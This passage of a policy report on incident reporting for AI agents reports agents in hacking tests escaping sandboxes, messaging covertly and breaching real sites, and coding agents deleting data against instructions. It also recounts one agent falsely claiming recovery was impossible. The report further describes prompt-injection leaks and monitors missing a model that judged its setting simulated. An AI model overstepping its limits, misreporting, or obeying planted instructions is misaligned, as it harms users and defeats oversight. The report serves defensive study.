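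On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described less serious actions on real websites, including some run by the US government. In his log, Willison quotes a *New York Times* report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, which did not process them. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

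### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the Hugging Face intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorized messages and found cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

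On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken control of a service that the test environment relied on. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, or understand why it mattered. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems the following weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

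The May observation could reach the people who needed it more easily than a report from another company could, because they worked for the same firm and were responsible for the same systems. OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of behavior does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so responding to it can require several specialist teams. A public report on an AI agent could meet the same difficulty at any company that reads it, if the security team and the AI researchers each regard it as the other's responsibility.

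### Changes to how developers run tests

Searching old records finds past incidents but doesn't make future tests safer. That requires changing how the tests are run, and OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular have all announced such changes.

| Organization | Main changes announced | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation, less internet access, automated monitoring of models' reasoning during tests, clearer rules on who can stop a run | METR and Redwood Research reviewed part of the incident |
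| Anthropic | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, required practices for outside testers | METR agreed to investigate the four incidents |
| AISI | Internet access only with a specific justification, monitoring while tests run, checks that tasks are solvable | METR review planned |
| Irregular | More manual review of what models do, repeated checks of fictional company names, clearer agreement with customers on each test's setup | Not mentioned |

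Organizations made most of these changes in response to their own incidents, so the changes don't count as learning from a peer. Other causes also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked its measures partly to the expected abilities of its next model, Astra. Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April, but it said the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

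At least one of Anthropic's changes appears to come from OpenAI's incident. Fixing Irregular's fault required only closing an open connection. But Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure also showed the need to strengthen the barrier around its own test environments. Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and extended its existing practice of having its own models look for ways out. None of the incidents it had reported involved a model breaking out of its test environment, so Anthropic was fixing a weakness that only OpenAI had suffered from.

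Anthropic's researchers also built simulated tests, based partly on the published details of the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, to see whether its models would behave similarly. They thanked OpenAI for making the information public. Building these tests required far more detail than searching for past incidents had. In another simulation, based on Anthropic's own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict behavior on the real internet.

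Three of the organizations drew attention to tasks that agents could not solve as intended. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind its incident, and that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with each other were among those 198. AISI had accidentally set up some tests so that the agent thought it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. On August 31, after both accounts had appeared, Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm that every task was solvable before running it. Anthropic may have learned the need for this check from the other two organizations or from its own tests.

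Anthropic's requirements for outside testers are unusually easy for another organization to adopt. For instance, testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access," which may be false. They must confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and a monitor must be able to end a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had weaker safeguards on these tests than on their public products, partly because they had deliberately removed some to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later restored the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in a similar test fell more than a hundredfold. The companies behind the large outages of 2024 and 2025 had a similar gap in their safeguards, because they released code gradually but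 sent data everywhere at once.

Monitoring is harder than these lists may suggest. Almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, and Irregular found that ordinary detection tools also flag permitted actions. OpenAI reports that its current system, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried some of its reasoning monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The tools Anthropic uses to block actions in real time caught it. The two companies' monitors differ, but Anthropic's result is relevant to any developer planning to copy OpenAI's remedy.

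Outside reviewers have mostly examined what went wrong, which is easier than checking whether the repairs work. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

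### Data leaks through AI assistants

Few organizations run hacking tests on unreleased models, but millions of people use AI assistants that can read their email and files. In his log, Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in October that personal agents could pass harmful instructions to each other through email and shared documents, much as OpenAI's agents had influenced each other through a shared service.

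Researchers have been reporting a simpler version of this problem since 2023. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where an AI system will read them, and the system follows them. If the system can also see private data and send information out, such as by loading an image from another website, the attacker may be able to obtain the data without the user noticing.

| Made public | Product | Response |
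|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Partial defense in December 2023 |
| June 2023 | Microsoft's Bing Chat | Fixed before publication |
| November 2023 | Google's Bard | Fixed in October 2023 |
| June 2024 | GitHub's Copilot Chat | Fixed before publication |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Fixed before publication |
| September 2025 | Three parts of Google's Gemini | Fixed before publication |
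| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini Enterprise | Fixed after a private report in May |
| 2026 | OpenClaw, a personal agent | No patch; users must limit what the agent can do |

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the four flaws from 2023 and 2024, one of them with colleagues. Security companies found the later ones, including the three that Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes. Google had fixed all three by the time they became public, as SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) also reports. The table lists demonstrations by researchers, so it does not show that attackers stole anyone's data.

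Vendors usually fixed a flaw after someone privately showed it to them in their own product. That fits the notification trials, but it is weak evidence that vendors learned from reports about other companies' assistants. Microsoft and Google each fixed a leak of this kind in 2023 and had another in a different product two years later, so even within one company, fixing one product did not reliably prevent similar leaks in others.

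The later teams may still have read the earlier reports. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in the material it reads, so a vendor typically closes one route by which data can leave. A new product may open another route or connect the assistant to more private data. Venus, a DeFi protocol, made similarly narrow repairs after its first loss.

A patch can block one attack on an AI agent without fixing the wider weakness, as happened with OpenClaw. The security company Imperva found that the agent would follow instructions hidden in shared contacts, and the developers released a patch. Another company, Varonis, sent a single plain email to a test agent and got it to forward invented business data to an outsider. According to The Hacker News, no patch fixes that second weakness, so the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own. Users can limit any assistant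 this way, but they lose some of the convenience that made the agent attractive.

Like a list of hacked DeFi projects, the table also leaves out successful prevention, including any vendors that read about the Bing Chat leak and closed the same route before a researcher tried it. SecurityWeek, reporting on the Gemini Enterprise flaw, notes that security companies regularly demonstrate such attacks on well-known assistants, so an increase in reports may partly reflect more searching.

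### Data deletions

AI agents can also destroy data without any attacker. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code, when the agent deleted his live database despite his instruction not to make any changes. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that recovery was impossible. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the service would automatically keep live databases separate from those used in development. He promised a mode in which the agent could plan work without changing anything.

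That same month, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, lost files when the agent tried to move them into a folder it had failed to create. This happened too soon after the Replit accident for anyone to have redesigned a product in response. Google had both accidents to learn from by late 2025, when a user of Antigravity, a newer Google coding tool, reported that its agent had erased an entire drive after he asked it to clear temporary files.

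Replit's main fix would not have prevented either of Google's accidents, because Google's agents worked directly on files on the user's computer and there was no separate live database to protect. Google's developers would have had to recognize the broader lesson that an agent should not be able to make an irreversible change without approval or a backup. Google also let users choose how often the agent asked for permission, so a cautious design could still fail for someone who had turned those requests off.

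In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon engineers had allowed Kiro, the company's coding agent, to make changes that led to a 13-hour interruption of one AWS service in December 2025. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed the incident on an employee's overly broad access permissions, not on the AI, and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Engineers have long used limited permissions, backups and a second person's approval to protect live systems from human mistakes, so a company could have applied all three to its agents without reading about the Replit incident.

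## What a report on an AI agent incident should contain

Replit separated live databases from test ones after its accident, which would not have helped people whose agents deleted ordinary files. To apply a lesson to its own agent, another organization needs to know what the original agent could read and change, and whose approval it needed. Most incident report formats leave out at least some of this.

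### Where a CVE entry falls short

Companies use a CVE entry by comparing the versions it lists with their own inventory. The KEV catalog depends on the same comparison.

With agents, comparing version numbers can mislead in both directions. Suppose firms A and B run the same version of an email assistant. Firm A's assistant reads messages from strangers, can open confidential files and can send email without approval, so an outsider can email it instructions to find a file and send it back. At firm B, an employee must approve every outgoing message, which would probably stop the attack, but the version number matches both firms. Firm C built its own assistant on a different model but gave it the same three abilities as firm A's, so it has the same weakness, which no version number would reveal.

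At firm A, the model follows written instructions, the mail tool sends mail, and the file permissions are the ones the administrator chose, so nothing is broken in the ordinary sense. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, describe this kind of vulnerability as a property of the whole system. They add that agents choose tools and other agents at run time, so the combination behind an incident may never have existed when the developer tested the product.

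A CVE number is useful when a vendor can repair its own product. The 2025 leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot has one, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But the public record of that leak gives builders of other assistants little to work with. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reviewed the record in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* and could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken an attacker's hidden commands for the user's request or had recognized them and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent the mistake, but it would not stop a model from obeying commands it had recognized as an attacker's.

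### The fields experts propose

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which combines the views of 23 expert co-authors from universities and companies, proposes 17 fields for reports on attacks against agents. The fields are meant mainly for reconstructing an incident, but most also suggest something a peer could check.

| Field | What it records | What a peer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Outside text and files the agent used, with their origin and version | Does our agent read material that strangers can edit? |
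| Memory reads and writes | What the agent stored and later retrieved | Can text from one task influence a later one? |
| Tools, available and used | Every tool the agent could use, and each one it did use, with the exact request | Does our agent have this tool, and does it need it? |
| Autonomy, intended and actual | Approvals the design called for, and those that took place | Do people really review these actions? |
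| Identity and delegation | Who or what started the task, and whose permissions the agent used | Can someone get an agent to do what they may not do themselves? |
| Trust boundaries | Which people, data and components the system trusts, and how far | Can a web page or a shared file give our agent orders? |
| Other agents | Which agents took part, and their messages | Can one agent's output redirect another? |

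Several fields come in pairs because an agent may be used differently from how it was designed. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents' tools with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. If a report shows that an attacker exploited a tool the agent never needed, a peer organization can remove that tool from its own agent without losing anything it needs. The autonomy fields would have shown whether a Google coding agent asked permission before deleting files or its user had turned those requests off.

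A report should cover the agent's memory because an attacker can plant instructions there a little at a time, long before they take effect. EU law requires organizations to keep certain AI logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices such an attack.

Some of the 17 fields should never appear in a public report. One is the authentication tokens the agent used, because a token that still works would let any reader into the system. The paper distinguishes between what an organization should log and what it should disclose, but leaves open which fields to disclose and which should be mandatory. Nobody has tested the list on people trying to protect their own agents.

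### Other formats and databases

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled these, and the term describes visible behavior without implying a humanlike mind. In Anthropic's incidents, training that left the models too willing to take risks would be a system factor, the open internet connection would be a contextual factor, and explaining away signs of a real target would be a cognitive error. Anthropic's July account dealt mostly with the connection, and a report form with a heading for each group might have prompted the company to examine the models more closely.

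The framework covers agent incidents in general. For attacks, Pustozerova and colleagues would add records of memory, delegation and messages between agents.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, designed its format for different readers, policymakers who want to compare incidents across countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version, its autonomy, the action taken and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional. The OECD drew the items from four existing frameworks with 88 items between them, so the list largely reflects what people already collected. It kept the ten items that appeared in at least three frameworks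 and added 19 that it judged useful.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this format with two others. The European Commission's draft template covers the exact product, down to serial and software version numbers, what went wrong, and the likely cause. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes more technical documentation. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences to a lack of agreement on what incident reports are for. A regulator deciding whether to investigate needs far less detail than an engineer looking for the same weakness.

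Public databases have similar gaps. The table draws on a comparison by the team behind the newest one, the Agent Incident Registry. That team had an interest in showing what the other databases lacked.

| Database | Source of its records | What it mainly classifies | Required details on how an agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports | Harm, under several optional schemes | None, though optional fields cover some |
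| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News stories | Harm, severity, people affected, country | None |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources, chosen by hand | Risk, harm, sector, type of system | None |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Cause, type of risk, severity | None |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | Trigger, autonomy, safeguards, outcome | Yes, with "unknown" allowed |

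### What 487 public records contain

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this information is already public. The researchers searched advisories, incident databases, court records, news reports and other sources, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has at least one source the researchers could open and a direct quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review does not measure how often two people working separately would agree.

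| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Private report of a flaw, later published | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

These figures cover only what people published, so they don't measure how often agents fail. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

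Such categories can easily mislead, as the registry shows. Among those 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of the ones about simple assistants and 54% of the ones about fully autonomous systems. This gap doesn't show that autonomy causes harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Of the 83 records on assistants, 76 are private reports or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, while more than half of those on fully autonomous systems are attacks or accidents. When the researchers gave every level of autonomy in the full catalog the same mix of sources, the share of records involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

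Information on safeguards was too sparse to analyze. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not show how any safeguard had performed. How much access the agent's tools had was unknown in all 487. A company choosing between an approval step and a restricted account would want to know which had failed elsewhere, but public reports seldom include this. They are even less likely to mention a safeguard that worked, because when a safeguard works, there is usually no incident to report.

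### Turning incidents into tests

Developers can also use incident reports to find gaps in their own tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases that combine each of 17 tools a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the material the tool returns. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve types of system. None tests whether an agent will do damage when nobody is attacking it, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a live database, as Replit's did.

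A generative AI system took the action in only 38 of the registry's 92 no-attacker failures, so the gap is smaller than the total implies. Another 44 involved systems without generative AI, mostly autonomous physical machines, which are outside the scope of a prompt-injection test. The 38 failures are still enough to justify tests without an attacker. A developer could base one on the Replit accident by giving an agent a disposable copy of a database, telling it to change nothing, introducing a fault it might try to repair, and checking whether it obeys.

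*AIR* (2026), which is unrelated to the registry despite its name, describes a system that automates part of the response. The system detects an incident, limits the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers counted a rule as effective if it stopped the same incident in later runs. A rule can meet that standard and still leave related weaknesses open, as Venus's repairs did.

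Anthropic studied its incidents and found that its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added one. Another developer could build the same test without the victims' names, but it would need to know how the instructions described the environment, what the agent could actually reach, whether the task was solvable, and what evidence the agent saw that its target was real.

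### A record that a peer could act on

The test machines that Irregular unintentionally left connected to the internet are a useful example. A report with only the OECD's mandatory fields filled in might record that an AI model broke into companies' systems during a test and harmed their property. That would alert another organization that tests agents, but it wouldn't show what to check. The sample record below rearranges details from Anthropic and Irregular for such an organization.

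| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | An agent can reach the public internet from a test environment that its operators believe is sealed. |
| Applies if | You give agents hacking tasks, and nobody tests the environment's outside connections before each run. It does not matter which model or contractor you use. |
| Greater risk if | The instructions wrongly tell the agent it has no internet access, or do not list permitted targets. A fictional company in the exercise shares its name with a real website. The task has no valid solution. |
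| Search your logs | List every outgoing connection from the test machines, leaving out those to the model's own service. Search all commands and responses for public internet addresses. Review every case in which an outside machine replied. Include contractors' tests, and read to the end of each run. |
| Fix | Block all outgoing connections except to the model's own service, and keep the access keys for that service outside the environment. List the permitted targets and actions in the instructions. Check fictional names against real websites before each run. |
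| Test the fix | From the agent's machine, try to look up a web name you control and to connect to a server you control by its numerical address. Both attempts must fail. Repeat them from a machine that is online, where both must succeed. Do this before every run. |
| Limits | This does not protect against an agent that exploits a flaw in the barrier. |
| Revised | September 2026: the models' own behavior also contributed, so do not rely on them to stop. |

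The conditions leave out anything an organization could lack and still be exposed, such as OpenAI's software flaw. They also leave out the specific model, because models from several developers attacked the same real website. According to Irregular, its staff checked the fictional company's name when they designed the exercise but missed a little-known site that used it. Someone can also register a matching name later, so staff should repeat the check before every run.

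The log search adapts Anthropic's second, wider search of its records. The first, simple scan left about 1.9% of the records for closer review. At that rate, an organization with 10,000 records would have about 190 to examine, though hacking tests would probably produce more matches than Anthropic's broader collection did. Reading only the start of each run would not work, because Irregular reports that the incidents usually began hundreds of steps in.

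Most of the fix comes from Anthropic's rules for outside testers, but those rules don't prescribe the connection test. The test needs an attempt from an online machine because an open connection would look blocked if the server happened to be down. It includes a name lookup because an agent that can look up outside names may be able to send data out that way even if it can't load a web page.

Clear instructions can supplement the network block but not replace it. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In a different incident, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

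### Categories or narrative

The sample record is written in sentences, but Pustozerova and colleagues would rather keep free text out of standardized reports. They recommend categories broad enough that each covers many incidents, so that readers can't identify a particular organization. They worry that an attacker could target a company required to report incidents just so that the report reveals its secrets. Free text also makes it easier to hide confidential data in a report, and an attacker could manipulate an AI agent that helps write the report into disclosing too much.

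Categories also give analysts something to count, and they remind the writer to cover points that a free-form account might skip. Sidhu and colleagues note that open-ended questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers.

A broad category can be enough to start a search, as OpenAI's sparse first account was for Anthropic. "Agent reached the internet from a sealed test" would have given Anthropic most of what it needed for that search. But the same category would cover both OpenAI's software flaw and Irregular's open connection, which needed different repairs. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example of two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car. One happened after another vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after the car misread a stop sign, but a coarse classification could treat them as the same event.

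Protecting privacy also requires surprisingly broad categories. A form with six questions, each with five possible answers, allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If it were used for all 487 incidents in the registry, at least 15,138 combinations would be empty, and many of the others would contain a single incident that an informed reader could recognize. Merging categories or withholding rare combinations would protect the organizations involved, but it would also hide new kinds of failure until several organizations had suffered them. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff but do not say how large a group should be.

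New incidents often don't fit old categories. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology classification made before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other." Even the registry, whose categories are recent and specific to agents, has 113 records with a trigger classified as "other."

The dispute is over how much of the lesson a report can include without exposing the organization that suffered the incident. The phishing experiment that compared facts with stories can't settle it, because both versions contained the full lesson.

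### Reports in layers

One option is to write different versions of a report for different readers. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest this, with separate rules for public reports, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. Ezell and colleagues propose that reports include the exact version of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

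The public layer could then follow the sample record, which identifies no victim and contains no customer data or log extracts. Engineers need to know that a fictional name matched a real website, but they don't need to know which one. The public layer could also include categories alongside the text for anyone who wants to count incidents.

Anthropic has already done roughly this. It released an account of its incidents and a lightly redacted transcript of the one involving Mythos 5, and METR's investigators could see the transcripts it withheld. Anthropic had said in its July report that it could not release more at the time without exposing the affected organizations. Irregular recommends that companies agree on how to share transcripts before an incident, because negotiating the terms afterward takes time.

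Layers work only if the complete logs still exist. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Anthropic took about three months to discover its April incident. If a customer's agent had caused a similar incident and nobody had noticed for that long, the 30 days would have passed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or do other risky work.

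Lawyers may also move everything useful into the restricted layer. An easy safeguard would be to ask an engineer at another organization, before release, whether the public version is enough to check their own system. For some weaknesses, no safe public version exists yet, because a description specific enough for a peer to recognize the problem would also show an attacker how to exploit it.

### How much evidence supports each part

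Researchers have tested some parts of a good report much more thoroughly than others, and nearly all of that testing involved ordinary software or other industries.

| Part of a report | Best evidence that it leads peers to act | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Randomized notification trials | Researchers told owners which of their systems had the flaw, while a public record can only give conditions |
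| A specific, easy fix | Faster installation of small Apache updates; railroads learned more from recommendations than from analysis | Neither study was an experiment |
| A log search | Anthropic and Wikimedia searched their records after others' incidents | Two cases, and both organizations designed their own search |
| A test of the fix | Conic and Sonne knew the lesson but applied it wrongly | Shows a need for tests, not that peers would run them |
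| A public identifier | Developers of copied cryptocurrency code seemed readier to fix numbered flaws | Those flaws may have been more serious |
| Severity | Organizations installed Apache updates somewhat faster when they fixed severe flaws | A small effect compared with ease of updating |
| Memory, tools, autonomy, delegation | Expert judgment | No study of whether peers use them |

The advice on agents also draws on other industries. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) bases its recommendations on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. These comparisons are a reasonable starting point, but a report on an agent incident, unlike an airline's report form, also needs a field for information the agent retained from earlier conversations.

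A report needs some agent-specific fields despite the lack of evidence for them, because nobody could write the conditions, the search or the fix without knowing what tools the agent had. But the registry suggests that organizations would leave most of a long mandatory form blank if they disclosed no more than they do now. A writer could choose among the 17 fields by asking whether a different answer would have prevented the incident or made it less harmful. For the open connection, the writer would keep the tools, the trust boundaries and the degree of autonomy, and drop memory and messages between agents. For an assistant that acted on instructions a stranger had planted weeks earlier, memory would be the most important field.

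## Who should report AI agent incidents, when and to whom

A complete incident record helps other organizations only if they see it. The laws that now require AI incidents to be reported have the reports sent to government offices, and other organizations may learn very little of what those offices receive.

### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can follow the Act's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet this and their other duties under the Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power.

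| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Nothing required |
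| EU code of practice | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving a general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | Nothing required |
| SB 53 | Injury, death or catastrophe of certain kinds, or certain deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
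| RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

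Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. But a week earlier the EU had postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as ones used in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The postponed sections include the one that determines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether Article 73 obliges anyone to report anything yet.

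US federal rules on reporting AI incidents are still unfinished. In October 2026 the White House said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defense official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A broader rule on reporting cyberattacks was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). California and New York can accept suitable federal reporting rules in place of their own, so a federal process could eventually replace the state ones.

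### Incidents that harm nobody

Article 73 of the AI Act would not require a report on an incident that harms nobody, even if other organizations could learn a great deal from it. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. An applicant hides instructions in a CV, telling the agent to email the other applicants' files to an outside address. If the files go out, the leak may breach data protection law and count as a serious incident. If the company's mail filter stops the message, the agent's provider does not have to report it, because nobody has suffered a harm that the Act recognizes. Every other company with a similar agent has the same weakness in either case.

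Flaws that researchers find before attackers do fall into the same gap. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 doesn't cover weaknesses like the 2025 leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot unless they cause the kind of harm the Act defines. It probably wouldn't apply to Copilot anyway, because a general office assistant is not usually a high-risk system.

SB 53 also fits the incidents of summer 2026 badly. Two of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. The escape of OpenAI's agents might qualify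 as the fourth kind, but Claude's incident probably would not, since Claude used a connection that Irregular had left open.

The EU code comes closest because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. But a report under the code would have gone to the AI Office, whereas Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had told the public.

The voluntary US *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) takes a broader approach. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer reports that the document sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

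However, the definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, which the agencies do not treat as the primary cause of a control incident. The case of the agent that obeyed hidden instructions in the CV would therefore fall under ordinary cybersecurity reporting. This distinction makes sense for an agency studying loss of control, but a case in which an agent follows an attacker's orders and is stopped in time could fall outside both this definition and Article 73.

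### Reports that stop at the regulator

SB 53 also requires too little detail for an engineer at another company to know what to check. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance education publisher.

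That engineer won't see the reports in any case, because California exempts them from its public records law. The state can share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't provide for sharing them with other developers. CalMatters (2025) reports that even lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary, which must be anonymized and aggregated, is due on January 1, 2027. If a company discovers an incident early that month, other developers might first learn of it a year later, as part of a total. By contrast, Anthropic started searching its records within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026.

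Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53's aim as producing evidence on AI risks for future policy, and a yearly summary may be enough for that. It would therefore be unfair to judge the law only as a warning system. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues more generally that reporting rules should be tied to the policy purposes they serve. Warning peers is a separate purpose and needs its own provision. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk.

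A regulator can still be a good way to reach other organizations if it turns reports into advice. Railroads learned more from agencies' recommendations than from their analyses of accidents. California could require its emergency office to send an anonymous warning whenever a report describes a weakness that other organizations may share, with instructions for checking whether they have it. The office would need technical staff to write the warnings and a longer reporting form for them to work from.

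The duty to report also falls on developers, who may not be the first to know. Irregular was the only organization that could see that one fault affected four developers. A company that deploys someone else's agent may be the only one with the logs, and the owner of a website may notice the intrusion before anyone else. SB 53 lets members of the public file reports, but requires the state to review only those from developers. A better rule would require contractors and deployers to tell the developer, and the developer to warn everyone it knows to be exposed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as government.

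### Voluntary publication

Voluntary publication has the best record in AI so far of prompting other organizations to act, though the evidence is limited. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and public accounts of agents' activity preceded Wikimedia's search. Publication can reach organizations that no one thought to warn, which matters when nobody has a list of who runs similar agents.

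Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, object that the public cannot know what companies withhold. They argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent, no independent institution would have found the incidents or required disclosure. This slightly overstates the case for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion first, but Google's late confirmation of its own cases supports the argument. Freedman and Hadfield favor the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organizations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman leads Fathom, which promotes this approach.

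Such verifiers might not have found the incidents. Anthropic's were in only a few of its many test runs, and someone assessing a company's safety framework might never open those records. Companies forced to report may also write less. OpenAI's technical report and the transcript that Anthropic released contain far more than the information requested on SB 53's form. This is a good reason not to replace voluntary reports with compulsory ones, but a purely voluntary system lets a company publish nothing. Requiring a short public notice and leaving the full postmortem voluntary would deal with both problems.

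### Private sharing among developers

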